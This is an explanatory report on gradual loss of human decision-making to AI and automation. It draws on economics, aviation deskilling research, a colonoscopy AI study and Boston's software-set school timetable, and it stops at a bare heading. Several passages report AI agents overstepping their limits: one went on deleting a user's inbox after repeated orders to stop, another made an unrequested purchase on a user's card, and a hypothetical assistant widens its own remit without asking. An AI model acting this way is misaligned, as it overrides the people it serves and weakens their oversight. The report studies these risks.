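# Would People Notice and Resist Losing Their Own Decisions to AI? Evidence from Scheduling and Design Work

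## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI agents are programs that answer questions and also carry out tasks for a person, such as booking meetings, editing files or buying groceries. Much of the work that people now give them consists of small decisions, such as who meets whom and when, which of several layouts to develop, and which request to turn down. People usually keep the right to overrule the software, but they may still stop making these decisions themselves, and they may not notice that they have stopped.

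Suppose Ines, who leads a small design team, gives an AI assistant access to her calendar. In January the assistant proposes three times for each meeting and she picks one. By March she is taking the top suggestion nearly every time, so she lets the assistant book meetings and tell her afterwards. In June it starts declining invitations similar to ones she has turned down before and listing them in a Friday summary, which she stops reading after a few weeks. She has lost no rights, and can still open the calendar, reverse a booking or switch the assistant off. But by autumn she no longer chooses how to spend her week, and she would struggle to say who had asked to see her.

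### Four questions

Ines might be delighted with all this, or uneasy, or unaware of it. Four questions separate the possibilities, and they apply equally well to a pilot, a comic artist or a programmer:

1. Does the person notice the influence or the drift?
2. Does it feel uncomfortable?
3. Does the person act to take decisions back?
4. Does the action work?

Noticing influence is different from noticing drift. Influence affects a single decision, as when the assistant lists Tuesday first and Ines picks it. Drift is a change over months in how many decisions she makes. She could be well aware that the assistant tends to suggest early mornings and still miss the drift, because it isn't visible in any single meeting.

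People can notice the loss without feeling discomfort. Ines, for example, may see exactly what has happened and be glad of it. People can also feel discomfort without a clear cause, as a vague sense of not being on top of the week. Many uncomfortable people do nothing, because reclaiming decisions takes time or because an employer chose the software. Action can mean reversing one booking, narrowing the assistant's permissions, going back to scheduling by hand, or complaining to whoever runs the system.

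Whether the action works depends more on how someone set the system up than on the person's psychology. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents by what went wrong between people and agents. They concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. The same assistant, on the same task, could leave Ines in charge under one configuration but not another. In one of the incidents, an agent built on the OpenClaw software began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk. The user noticed and repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept deleting.

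### Keeping the right to decide while losing control of the decision

Economists had terms for Ines's position decades before AI assistants. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

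Their explanation turns on who knows what. A principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who in their paper is a human subordinate, face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability $E$, which rises with the effort she puts in. The agent learns it with probability $e$. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. How well she does from his proposal depends on how far their interests agree. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and write it $\alpha$: if her best project would yield a profit $B$, his favourite yields her $\alpha B$ on average. Her expected payoff is

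$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost to her of finding things out.

The middle term, $(1-E)e$, is the probability that the agent's proposal goes through unexamined, which gives the agent real authority over the decision. To use invented numbers, if Ines looks properly into 80% of her scheduling decisions and the assistant has a workable proposal 90% of the time, its proposals pass unexamined in 18% of cases. If she looks into only 10% of decisions, the figure rises to 81%, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

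Letting this happen can be reasonable. With a congruence of 0.95, her expected benefit, not counting her effort, falls from about $0.97B$ to $0.87B$, and she may well think the saved hours are worth more than the loss. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that push a principal the same way, including several familiar to busy people: overload, urgent decisions, and a reputation for intervening only in matters that are important to her.

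The analogy with software is imperfect in two ways. The human subordinate in the model favours certain projects because they bring him perks or a better career. A calendar assistant gains neither, but its maker's defaults may favour, say, short meetings packed closely together, which affects Ines as a lower $\alpha$ would. The second difference is more serious. Aghion and Tirole's principal always knows whether she is informed, so she knows when she is rubber-stamping, whereas Ines may skim the Friday summary and believe that she has checked it. The model covers how real authority moves from one party to another, but not whether the party losing it notices.

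### Names for the ways checking goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. For example, a colleague has told Ines that he can't meet on Thursdays, but she books a Thursday because the assistant shows it as free. This is also a commission error, which means acting on a system's wrong advice. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag. Ines makes one if the assistant doesn't warn her that the client's office is closed for a public holiday and she doesn't think to check.

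Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system because it has usually been right. After ten summaries without a mistake, Ines stops opening them. Complacency affects whether she looks, whereas automation bias can mislead her even when the contrary evidence is in front of her. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, notes that researchers have typically treated the two separately. It links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This is likely to be common with scheduling assistants, since people mostly hand over their calendars because they are busy with something else.

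Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine has taken over the work that kept it in practice. A designer who has let an image generator produce every first sketch for two years may no longer be able to rough out a page by hand. She may also have become worse at judging the generator's sketches. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) of a future in which people can delegate a task but cannot accurately judge the outcome. They connect this with Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation removes the routine practice people need for the hard cases it leaves them.

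Human oversight means the arrangements by which a person monitors an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. A small example is a rule that the assistant may not turn down a client until Ines has approved the refusal. Such arrangements can formally remain in place after the person has stopped paying attention. Tomašev and colleagues describe someone in this position as having nominal authority over decisions but no moral connection to the result. At worst, they add, an organisation keeps such a person in the process only to take the blame.

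Reactance is the urge to resist that people feel when they think their freedom to choose is threatened. For example, when the assistant announces that it has reserved Friday afternoons for focused work, Ines promptly schedules a meeting there that could have waited until Monday. Reactance is the only one of these terms that describes a tendency for people to take decisions back.

### Delegation and erosion

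Delegation is handing a task, or a decision within it, to an AI system, and it is not wrong in itself. Ines was exercising her authority when she changed the setting in March, because she knew what she was giving up and could reverse the change. She probably also got better meeting times, since software can compare eight calendars faster than she can.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, treat delegation as a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, so a person can give away nearly all the execution and keep the final say. But people can also keep the execution and give away much of the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use AI assistants in practice, reports that assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appear to have carried out word for word,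 perhaps deciding rather little themselves. Counting the tasks a person still performs is therefore a poor measure of what that person controls.

Reversibility also matters. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. A proposed meeting time is like a draft because it can still be changed, but a refusal sent to a client cannot be fully undone. Ines can apologise and rebook, but the client will still have read it.

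Some definitions of the danger blur these distinctions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a risk called "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its description covers both people delegating key decisions to AI systems and systems making decisions that diminish human control, and lists feeling disempowered or becoming "cognitively enfeebled" as possible results. This is too broad for the present question, though reasonable for a catalogue of risks, because it groups a knowing choice with a loss that nobody chose. Whether people do feel disempowered is also something this report needs to find out, so it should not be part of the definition.

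Erosion, unlike delegation, is a gradual loss of real authority that the person did not choose and cannot easily reverse. One sign of it is that the arrangement grew in scope without the person widening it. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots, distinguishes customisation, in which the user explicitly sets the machine's behaviour, from adaptation, in which the robot initiates the change. Ines customised her assistant in March, but she learned only from a summary that it had adapted to her in June.

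Erosion also differs from what Wang and colleagues call a boundary violation, in which an agent does more than the user asked within the current task. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. People notice an event like that, but two of Wang and colleagues' other categories are slower and closer to Ines's case. One is "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions granted for one purpose gradually spread to broader activities. The other is a dependency in which people come to rely on the agent for judgment or tasks they used to manage themselves.

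People can become less able to take a decision back even if they can still switch the assistant off. Ines's colleagues may have got used to writing to the assistant instead of her. She may also have lost track of which clients resent a morning call, something she used to know from arranging the calls. Switching the assistant off would then give her back the work but not the ability to do it well.

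The case is harder if Ines reviews everything the assistant declined and finds that she would have declined it all herself. Someone who cares mainly about results will say she has lost nothing. Someone who cares about control will answer that she was lucky, since she had no way of knowing until she looked. Both have a point, but the second view seems closer to what people mean by being in charge of something, and on that view she can lose control even if the assistant does no harm.

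None of this requires very advanced AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that individuals and groups can lose varying degrees of control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) repeats a distinction between active loss of control, where an AI system undermines the people supervising it, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Ines's loss, if it is one, is passive, and so is much of what worries writers who think whole societies could gradually lose control.

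### Whether discomfort gives warning

One expectation is that discomfort works as an alarm. People care about making their own choices, so they feel a threat to that freedom and push back before they have lost much of it. Reactance theory, which Brehm proposed in 1966, describes this response. In *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) explain that when something threatens or removes a person's freedom, reactance rises and the person tries to restore the freedom, for instance by doing the very thing that was under threat. More severe threats arouse stronger reactance, as a good alarm should. Who initiates the delegation may also matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students using a general-purpose agent, cites earlier research suggesting that people feel more in control when they initiate delegation themselves, and that delegation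 initiated by the system can trigger reactance.

Wheeler and colleagues open their paper with an invented user who fits this picture. Maya approves four of her agent's suggestions with a tap, including a cheaper flight and a dinner recipe, but hesitates when it offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay. If most people are like Maya, they will give away trivial decisions and stop at the ones that matter to them, and there is little to worry about.

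The opposite expectation is that people grow more comfortable with use and never become alarmed. Each correct booking gives Ines a reason to check the next one a little less, and each new power the assistant acquires is small compared with those she has already got used to. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations to describe the range of decisions a person accepts without scrutiny. On this view, the zone widens with use. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make the related point that the harm from companion chatbots can lie in the pattern of many exchanges, even when each is fluent and appropriate on its own. They list the migration of decisions from the user to the system among the mechanisms.

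Reactance theory also partly supports this gloomier view. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, people must be aware of a freedom and feel capable of exercising it before it counts as a freedom for them. Ines is therefore unlikely to feel reactance over an invitation she never saw. A designer who no longer trusts her own drawing may not feel that the generator has taken a choice from her, because drawing the page herself no longer seems like an option. And when people try to restore a freedom and fail, reactance can give way to a sense of defeat, so people who don't complain may have already tried to resist and failed.

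Both sides accept that people value control, but they disagree about whether people would notice losing it while they could still do something about it. Maya's agent asked permission, and it jumped from recipes to medication in a single morning. Ines's assistant moved gradually and did not ask about the June change. Discomfort may protect people from the first kind of product but not the second.

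This makes contentment hard to interpret. We would expect Ines to be satisfied whether she had delegated sensibly or gradually lost her authority without noticing, so asking how she feels about the assistant will not settle which happened. It would be more informative to ask her which invitations the assistant declined last month, and then watch what happens when she tries to take the job back.

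## Pilots in automated cockpits

Airline pilots have spent decades supervising machines that do much of their old job. In a modern airliner, an autopilot moves the controls and an autothrottle sets the engine power. When a pilot flies by hand, a flight director shows which way to steer. A flight management computer guides the aircraft along a route the crew entered before departure. The captain keeps formal authority over these systems and can usually switch to flying by hand.

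Pilots have more reason than Ines to notice if they are losing control. They train regularly, examiners check them, and they are on board when something goes wrong. Researchers have also taken the automation away from pilots and watched what happened, which nobody has done with Ines.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of what supervising a machine does to people, is mostly about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the human operator's job harder. She starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and want to remove them. These designers automate whatever they know how to and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's two main jobs are then to watch that the automatic system is working and to take over when it isn't.

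Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring for a long time may be a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which a classroom course can't replace.

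Operators can also lose, within a single shift, their mental picture of what a process is doing and what it will do next. People who run the process by hand keep this picture in their heads, and Bainbridge notes that they may come into the control room up to half an hour early to build it. An operator who has only been watching doesn't have it when the alarm sounds, and may have to act before they have time to form it.

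When an operator has to take over from a failed automatic system, something unusual is probably happening, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average and to have less to do than usual. But the operator is out of practice because of the automation, and the emergency adds to the work.

Bainbridge argues that careful watching does not solve this. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers may require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in, much as programmers can approve a coding agent's requests without reading them. A deeper difficulty is that an operator cannot check each decision as it happens if the company installed the computer because it decides faster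 and better than a person. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has lost real authority, however conscientious she is.

Bainbridge also saw why the loss of skill might stay hidden for a long time. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, and they bring those skills to the new job. Their successors will never have learned them. After twenty good years, a company could therefore conclude that its arrangements for manual takeover work, when they have depended on operators who were trained before automation.

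Her paper also mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connects this with the value people place on skill. Skilled operators know that they can take over if they need to, whereas those who only monitor have a very boring job with a lot of responsibility and no chance to develop the abilities it requires. This is only one anecdote, and the operators evidently still knew how to run the plant. But it shows that people will sometimes resist automation that works, and that managers can prevent this by being present.

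### What happens to checking

Bainbridge reasoned from what psychologists knew about skill and attention. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

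For some participants, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. When Parasuraman and colleagues had participants only monitor the automation, however, the participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability.

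So the participants could see the failures, but steering and fuel competed for their attention, and the machine's steady performance gave them little reason to look away from those tasks. The decline was also fast. Ines's drift took months, but people in a laboratory can stop checking properly in under an hour.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then asked whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have caught without one. In their experiment, published in 1999, 80 students flew a simple simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes the setup. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map, and responded when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told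 this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

The students faced 100 events over eight trials. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today (2000), students with the aid made omission errors, missing about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following about 65% of its wrong instructions even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

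The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped on the 88 events where it worked. Accepting the aid makes sense if every event matters equally, but much less sense if the rare events it gets wrong include an engine fire.

Skitka also gave the students a questionnaire, and their answers are evidence about whether people notice the change. Students with the aid reported trying just as hard as students without it, and found the task just as difficult. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. So people can be fairly sceptical of a machine and still do what it says. The students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, so some of them may have been partly aware that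 they were doing this.

Professional pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. A survey alone would have suggested that these pilots were not prone to automation bias.

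*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of this research, reports that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, so inexperience does not explain such results. It also reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Teaching can still reduce some of the errors. Skitka found that students who had learned about both commission and omission errors made fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation centres on attention, which makes the limits of instruction easier to understand, because telling people to be careful does not reduce the number of things they have to watch.

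### Which skills lasted and which faded

These experiments involved pilots and students who had an aid in front of them, so they don't show how years of automation affect a pilot's ability to manage without it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this by putting 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Each flew with a copilot who worked for the researchers and would carry out routine tasks on request but would not point out problems or suggest solutions.

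The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival phase, pilots flying with neither autopilot nor flight director strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had some lapses, especially in holding their speed after abandoning a landing, but Casner and colleagues described the overall problem as rustiness. This fits a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their well-learned hand and eye skills, while their memory for procedures and their awareness of position deteriorated.

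Navigation without the flight management computer went much worse. Pilots had to use older radio beacons and keep track of their own progress along the route. Nearly all of them could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. The trouble came when they had to work out where they were and what should happen next:

- Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it.
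- Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing if they could not see the runway, most of them by several miles.
- Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without an error of this sort. Casner told Inside Science that mentally keeping track of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work", and that the worrying problems appeared there.

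The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the usual warnings for those faults. In all but one of the 48 cases, the pilots remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter was faulty, only 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots flew on until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling, which means losing lift. Half of them triggered that warning four or more times, and one triggered it 13 times. These pilots had more trouble working out what the problem was and what to do about it than noticing it.

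Casner and colleagues looked for an explanation in what pilots think about while the automation flies. An experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds had wandered about 20% of the time on autopilot and about 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggest that people keep the skill if they follow along while the computer navigates and lose it otherwise. That seems plausible, but with 16 pilots and a single session, the causation could run another way. For example, pilots who were always weaker navigators may find it harder to stay interested.

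The study also has no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so the decline is inferred from their training histories and the pattern of errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has summarised the study as finding that cognitive skills erode quickly without practice, but Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not have measured how quickly skills eroded.

In a short survey before the flights, 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, though usually with the flight director still showing them where to steer. Only two ever turned everything off, and none practised navigating without the computer. Many of these pilots therefore recognised a risk of losing skills and acted on it, but they mostly practised hand-flying, which lasts fairly well without practice, and neglected navigation, which had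 faded. Perhaps this is because hand-flying feels more like flying. Pilots notice at once when they steer clumsily, but while the map display is working, they may never find out that they can no longer keep track of a route.

### How the loss came to light

Official documents suggest that regulators were alerted mainly by sources other than pilots' complaints, which is evidence against relying on unease as a warning. An advisory committee on airline training told the FAA that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, had a long list of accidents and incidents in which poor monitoring played a part. In each one, the crew failed to observe and respond to something critical that was affecting the flight path. The committee cited Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as the clearest examples. It also blamed airlines for inadequate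 monitoring policies and poor training.

These accidents are evidence that crews failed to monitor the aircraft, not that pilots had forgotten how to fly. A crew may have all its skills and still not be looking at the airspeed. Regulators had separate evidence of a decline in handling. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, refers to an analysis of data from normal flights, incidents and accidents that found an increase in manual handling errors. A working group on flight-deck automation also found that manual flying skills had degraded.

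Some pilots were surely uneasy too, and official documents are a poor place to look for private worries. The survey in Casner and colleagues' study suggests that many pilots had thought about the matter. But it took investigators and people comparing records from many flights to establish that the problem was general. Individual pilots see only their own flights, nearly all of which end well with the automation on.

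### What the regulators did

The FAA issued its alert on 4 January 2013. It said that automatic flight systems were useful and had improved safety, but warned that using them continuously could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into a dangerous state. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as periods of low workload. It also noted that having extra crew on a flight can leave some pilots with less practice. Three months later, the European regulator, EASA, issued its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), which was also advisory.

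Both regulators were writing mainly to airlines, which was sensible because a pilot who wants to practise can do little if company policy or the day's schedule discourages it. Thirty years earlier, Bainbridge had similarly proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She added that if this suggestion seemed laughable, the company would have to pay for simulator practice.

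The follow-up, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), is more detailed. By then the agency had added several exercises to mandatory airline training, including flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall. The alert lists Casner and colleagues' study among its related guidance, and defines manual flying as requiring cognitive as well as physical skills. The FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and possibly whole flights. It also advised letting them practise with different combinations of the automation on and off, including with the flight director off. Practice without the flight director matters because Casner and colleagues had concluded that following one by hand probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp.

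The agency also advised airlines against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. The captain should decide case by case, after weighing things like weather, traffic and fatigue.

There is a good argument for this, since practising in heavy traffic with a tired crew could cause the accident that practice is supposed to prevent. It also gives a real decision back to the pilot. But it relies on pilots to know when they need practice and what kind, and the 16 pilots in the simulator had not judged that well. A minimum number of hours would not depend on pilots noticing that they are rusty, but nobody seems to know what the number should be.

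The most recent major guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), treats hand-flying, managing the automation and monitoring as parts of a single job, controlling the aircraft's path and energy. This seems closer to what the research found, because a pilot who can steer but has lost track of the route is not really in control. It is harder to say whether all this advice has restored pilots' skills. Neither of the FAA's alerts gave figures for how often or how well pilots flew by hand, so they provide no baseline for measuring improvement.

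### Doctors who lost their AI for the day

Pilots have had automation for most of their careers, but a study of colonoscopy suggests that automation could affect unaided work within months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

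*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced such a tool. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without AI once they were used to having it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been working for an average of nearly 28 years.

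Before they had the AI tool, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With the AI switched on, the rate in the later period was 25.3%, still below the doctors' earlier rate without it. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, the many earlier trials that compared examinations with and without AI will have exaggerated how much it helps.

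There are serious objections, most of which Budzyń and colleagues raise themselves. They did not randomly assign anyone to the earlier or later period, so the periods could have differed in other ways. One difference was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully. Doctors do much of their looking while withdrawing the camera, so the time they spent on this would help to test the explanation, but the researchers had no data on it.

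The fall was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, as one would expect if those centres had merely had a lucky few months before the tool arrived. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. These findings don't rule out an effect of AI, but they leave its size very uncertain.

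There is also contrary evidence. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents the results of a separate study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. Doctors may well learn from the tool in some settings and rely on it in others. For now, the Polish result is better read as a reason to run randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues also call for, than as an established fact about doctors.

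Even if AI did cause the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. It would be strange for doctors to lose in three months a skill they had practised for decades, particularly since they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI. This sounds more like complacency that carries over to when the tool is off. The distinction matters in practice because a doctor who is paying less attention could probably recover much faster than one who has forgotten what to look for.

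Budzyń and colleagues did not ask the doctors whether they had noticed the decline. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who helped to lead the study and works at one of the four centres. On average, each of the 19 doctors did about 34 examinations without AI in the later period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old detection rate and about eight at the new one. A difference of two patients in three months would be hard to notice, especially because a doctor who misses an adenoma sees only what looks like a healthy bowel.

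## School timetables and work shifts set by software

Parents in Boston could easily see that their children's school hours were changing, whereas the Polish doctors could hardly have noticed that they were finding fewer adenomas. On 7 December 2017, the city's school district announced each school's start time for the following autumn, and some families found that their children would start two hours earlier. Officials had used an optimisation program to help set the times. Someone may be comfortable with a scheduling agent she chose herself, but these parents had not chosen the software and could not change its settings.

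Employers' software also sets shifts for workers in shops and cafes, based on how many customers it predicts will come. These workers have objected for more than a decade, but they have won changes more slowly and less completely than the Boston parents did.

### How Boston chose its start times

Start times affect what a city spends on school buses. If one school opens at 7:30 and another at 8:30, the same bus can often serve both, so many districts spread start times across the morning. In *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the method they developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and applied in Boston.

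The problem is hard because nobody can choose a time for one school without considering the others. In slightly simplified form, let $x_{s,t}$ equal 1 if school $s$ starts at time $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. Each school gets exactly one time, and the software looks for the timetable with the lowest total penalty:

$$\sum_{s,s'}\sum_{t,t'} c_{s,t,s',t'}\;x_{s,t}\;x_{s',t'}$$

Here $c_{s,t,s',t'}$ is the penalty for starting school $s$ at time $t$ while school $s'$ starts at $t'$. It is high if the two times require two buses where one could have done both runs. Penalties that concern only one school, such as one for a high school that starts before 8 a.m., go into the terms where $s$ and $s'$ are the same. The district's operations chief, John Hanlon, said there were 1.8 octodecillion possible arrangements. That is about the number of ways to assign each of 120 schools one of three start times.

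People still had to decide what the software should penalise. Boston's officials wanted high schools to start later, so that teenagers could get more sleep, and elementary schools to finish earlier, so that young children could get home before sunset. They also wanted to spend less on buses. Superintendent Tommy Chang also defended the change on grounds of fairness, GBH (2017) reported. Under the existing timetable, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the new one, just under half of each group would start that early, which would be more equal but would give many more children in every group an early start.

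A formula like this accounts for how far a school's start time moves only if someone includes a penalty for moving it. Whatever weight Boston gave to disruption, its timetable would give 105 of the city's 125 schools new start times, according to WBUR (2017). The share of high schools starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27% to 94%, as officials wanted. But 17 schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, and five at least two hours later.

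### Fifteen days of protest

Since the previous autumn, the district had consulted people through community meetings, a website and a survey that drew more than 10,000 responses. Most respondents preferred a start between 8 and 8:30. But a parent who supported the goal of more sleep for teenagers could not tell what it would mean for her own child's school until the list appeared.

WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes how the new start times would affect several families. The Henderson School, which teaches disabled and non-disabled children together, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Roy Karp's three-year-old daughter Lucy, a Henderson pupil, got her breakfast slowly overnight through a feeding tube, and the family needed almost two hours to leave the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically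 fragile children, so Henderson parents could not understand the change. One of them, Leslie Candy, asked whether anybody had considered taking the school out of the calculation.

At Mendell Elementary School, the day would end at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10 p.m. Patrick Banfield, an attorney whose wife also worked, said his five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school. He expected the extra after-school care to cost parents thousands of dollars.

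By Sunday morning, a petition against the timetable had more than 4,500 signatures. The following Wednesday, parents shouted at Chang during a meeting where he defended the plan. The Associated Press (2017) reported that by Friday he was reconsidering. On 22 December, 15 days after the announcement, he withdrew the new times. A group of parents had planned a demonstration at City Hall for that day. GBH (2017) reported that Chang wrote that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

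At first the district had offered families much less. Its website suggested after-school programmes, letters of explanation to employers and transfers to other schools, but did not offer to rerun the calculation for a single school. One reason may be that the formula linked schools through their buses. Moving the Henderson back to 8:30 might leave a bus in the wrong place for another school, which would then need a new time too. When school times are linked like this, thousands of parents can have an easier time getting the whole plan scrapped than one family has getting a correction.

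### What the parents objected to

Parents in Boston noticed the change, disliked it, acted, and won, so resistance there looks like a complete success on the four questions, although the parents had never chosen when their schools opened. Officials had made that decision before the software arrived, and they could still reject the software's schedule, as Chang did. The parents were defending the childcare, sleep and working hours they had arranged around the old times.

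Reactions to the timetable also depended on what people got from it. Many high-school students and their parents celebrated online, although their new times came from the same calculation. Maggie Mancuso, who had three children at the Henderson, was pleased that they would be home earlier. Many of the angry parents said they supported the changes for high schools. At one meeting a parent told officials that their algorithm didn't work and demanded that they fix it, which was an objection to the result and would still leave the scheduling to software.

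Candy's question is closer to an objection about who decides. She thought the district had made the decision automatically, without anyone considering what kind of school the Henderson was. But she would presumably have had less reason to ask if the school had kept its 8:30 start.

The protesters also may not have represented everyone who had a stake. GBH described the parents at Chang's meeting as mostly white, and white children had the fewest early starts under the timetable that the withdrawal preserved. Families whose children already started before 8 a.m. had lived with early mornings for years, so they had no shocking new list to protest against. However, Metro reported that the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, also objected because it thought the changes would disproportionately harm families of colour. The protest showed that many people found the plan intolerable,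 but it did not show that the old timetable was fairer.

### Why the bus software stayed

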